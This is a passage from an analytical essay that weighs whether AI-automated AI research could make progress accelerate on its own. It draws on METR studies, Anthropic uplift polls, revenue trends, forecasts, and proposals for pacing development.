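In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute by using changes in their relative prices. Their findings were inconclusive. One difficulty is that larger models may need larger experiments. If each experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the final run's compute, a lab whose final runs become ten times as large can do only a tenth as many experiments on the same chips.

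Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to be informative. With twice the labour, R rises to 1.33 under the first formula. It would rise to 1.41 if labour and compute were easier to substitute for each other and had equal weight, as in R = C^0.5 · L^0.5. Few managers could tell these apart. Ten times the labour would be harder for them to imagine, but asking about it would be more useful because the two formulas would give 1.8 and 3.2.

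Supporters of the loop view can reply that better judgment reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose a lab normally tests 20 ideas to find one that works. If an AI system could recognise ten of the bad ideas without testing them, the same chips would produce twice as many successes, as if C had doubled. With ten times the labour as well, R would rise to 3.3 instead of 1.8.

There is clearly room for such savings. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, most of which went on ideas that failed.

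But better judgment can't replace compute indefinitely. In the example, even perfect judgment would eliminate only 19 of every 20 experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues also chose their experiments badly, so this reply depends on an ability that AI systems have not yet shown on open questions.

Compute may limit how much good ideas help, as well as the search for them. Algorithmic progress looks faster at frontier scale than in small models, which suggests that some improvements pay off only in large training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves it at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. A lab in this position would gain nothing from better algorithms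 until it had more training compute.

### A calculation from public data

Cunningham and colleagues combine these ideas into a test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if labs stopped adding people and chips. It doesn't require AI to do all the research. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is r, which they put at 1.
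- **The effect of better models on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- **The effect of better algorithms on models.** A lab gains about 6.5 ECI points each time algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or 2.72.

The last figure comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The figure seems reasonable because it implies a total yearly gain close to the real one. A yearly tripling of efficiency would add about 7 points, and the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add another 9 to 10. The total of 16 to 18 points is only a little above the 14 to 16 points a year that the industry has actually gained.

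If r is 1, better models must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per ECI point to pass the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if its research productivity rose by more than about 15% when staff switched to the newer model.

To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time don't clearly show any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift in the poll on Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a rise of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

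The true figure could be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also describes people's own work, which is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.1 times as fast, or only 5% faster per ECI point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The October polls are weak evidence, but they allow a rough check, because the uplift that staff reported had doubled within a few months. That doubling meets the threshold of 15% per point only if the models improved by no more than about five points over the same period. At their current pace, Anthropic's models gain five points in about two months. Taken at face value, the newer polls therefore also suggest that Anthropic was below the threshold, though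 perhaps not far below.

The conclusion depends even more on r. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call it "very loose" and a first draft.

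A loop that fails the test can still speed up progress a great deal. The paper's figures for the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. Each improvement in algorithms therefore leads, through better AI, to a second improvement 0.56 times as large as the first, then a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on. Together they add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original improvement. As long as labs keep adding people and chips at the usual rate, algorithmic progress could end up at least 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and would then stay at that speed.

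### Bursts of progress

The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A short robot clears the low branches quickly, but people still have to pick the higher ones. Similarly, a lab that deploys a new model might see several quick gains and then very few until a better model arrives.

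METR's work on the NanoGPT contest is consistent with this so far. METR gave six AI models the contest's training program as it stood in March 2026, after people had improved it many times. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions. This is a hard test because most of the easy improvements had already been made. But a lab's main training program is in a similar state, so the result is relevant to frontier research.

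Bursts can also occur because AI helps with some parts of training more than others. By Amdahl's law, once AI has made one part much more efficient, further work on that part hardly speeds up training as a whole. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already reaches 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If so, AI could get very good at improving its own algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The checkability view would then be partly right even if the acceleration sustained itself. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although an AI system that optimises benchmarks might discover something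 that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Data is another possible limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining data may be a one-time gain, because a lab can remove the same junk only once. Reinforcement learning tasks are easier to keep adding, and AI systems could help build them. Others argue that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

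### Paying for more chips

The number of chips is mostly fixed in the examples so far. In practice, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce better models. This economic loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He notes that this may not mean that anything has sped up. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

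For example, one company might have revenue of 80 and grow 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 20 and grows tenfold. Their total revenue would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate had changed. The total's growth rate would keep rising only until the faster-growing company made up nearly all of the revenue.

A single lab can use its revenue to outbid others for chips, but the industry as a whole is limited to the chips that exist, and their total computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. More money can pay for more chip factories and power stations, but those take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that labs might "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy might not grow fast enough to fund ever-larger investments.

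### METR's finding on bottlenecks

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR added that it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

Reports of this finding differ. The sentence that The Indian Express quotes is about bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and Infobae describes the finding the same way. Mowshowitz describes it as a finding that nothing would prevent progress from accelerating further. His version is the stronger claim, because progress could continue without accelerating.

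METR seems to think the pace of AI development could by default accelerate further, judging by a summary of its view from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, which ETV Bharat reproduces. According to the summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. "No evidence of major obstacles" could mean that METR studied detailed forecasts of compute and data and found plenty of both. It could also mean that the evidence was too ambiguous to show whether there are major obstacles. The second reading is hard to dismiss given how unsure METR was about interpreting the redacted evidence.

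METR's finding doesn't conflict with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. The calculation is about whether progress would keep speeding up if labs stopped adding people and chips, while METR's finding is about whether something will hold back one company in the coming year, when it will presumably keep adding both. A loop with a strength of 0.56 could help double the pace and meet no obstacle for 12 months, but still be too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

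Some of the same people also worked on both results. Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, and in their July note on the paper they reviewed possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and wrote that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

If Anthropic's private data showed that each ECI point makes research more than 15% more productive, the paper's conclusion would no longer hold for Anthropic, even with r at 1. The company could publish that productivity figure, or its yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, without explaining how it achieved either. Rivals would learn something about its position, but much less than they would from a description of its methods.

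### Forecasts of automated AI research

Most forecasts made before the summer of 2026 treated a large acceleration as unlikely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The doubling at Anthropic makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the forecast because it concerns benchmark scores at one company.

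Some forecasters expected progress to slow instead. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A lab can quickly raise that share from 1% to 50%, but after that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the lab's total compute. No such slowdown had appeared at Anthropic by October 2026, though the forecast period runs through 2027.

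Newer forecasts tend to extend recent trends. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

The projected date of near-full automation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude led about 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% around February 2027 and 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Todd's date for near-full automation falls between those given by the two curves.

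Neither curve shows when the process could run without people, because Anthropic's index counts work that Claude leads under supervision. The share of work that Claude did with full autonomy was still zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, but Todd's forecast assumes that they will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were.

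Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, about a year later than the date Todd extrapolates. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and has said publicly that it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors.

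All these dates are about what AI will be able to do. A lab could reach full automation in 2028 and find that r is 0.7, in which case progress would jump and then slow down. It could also pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration well before then, while people still chose the experiments, if its agents became useful enough at everything else.

### Deliberate limits on the pace

Companies, governments and local residents also affect how fast the loop runs. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist. Developers can build elsewhere, but a delay of a few months matters more when models improve quickly.

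Unlike the effect of a chip shortage, the effect of a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes grows as the loop speeds up. For the example with r = 1.2, we can estimate an upper limit on this effect by assuming that each doubling requires one new model and that older models contribute nothing during the wait. A 90-day wait would then lengthen the first doubling, which takes 12 months, by about 25%, and the tenth, which takes 3.4 months, by almost 90%. Every doubling would take at least 90 days, so A could no longer become infinite in a finite time.

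A lab that waits alone may fall behind, and an agreement between labs would need a measure of progress that each could check in the others. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments.

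Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute if every lab tests its models on the same hidden text and adjusts for differences in how models divide text into fragments. But it reflects only the progress made in pretraining. A lab that had reached an agreed limit could move its compute to reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in code and mathematics, and its models could keep getting better at AI research while their perplexity stayed the same.
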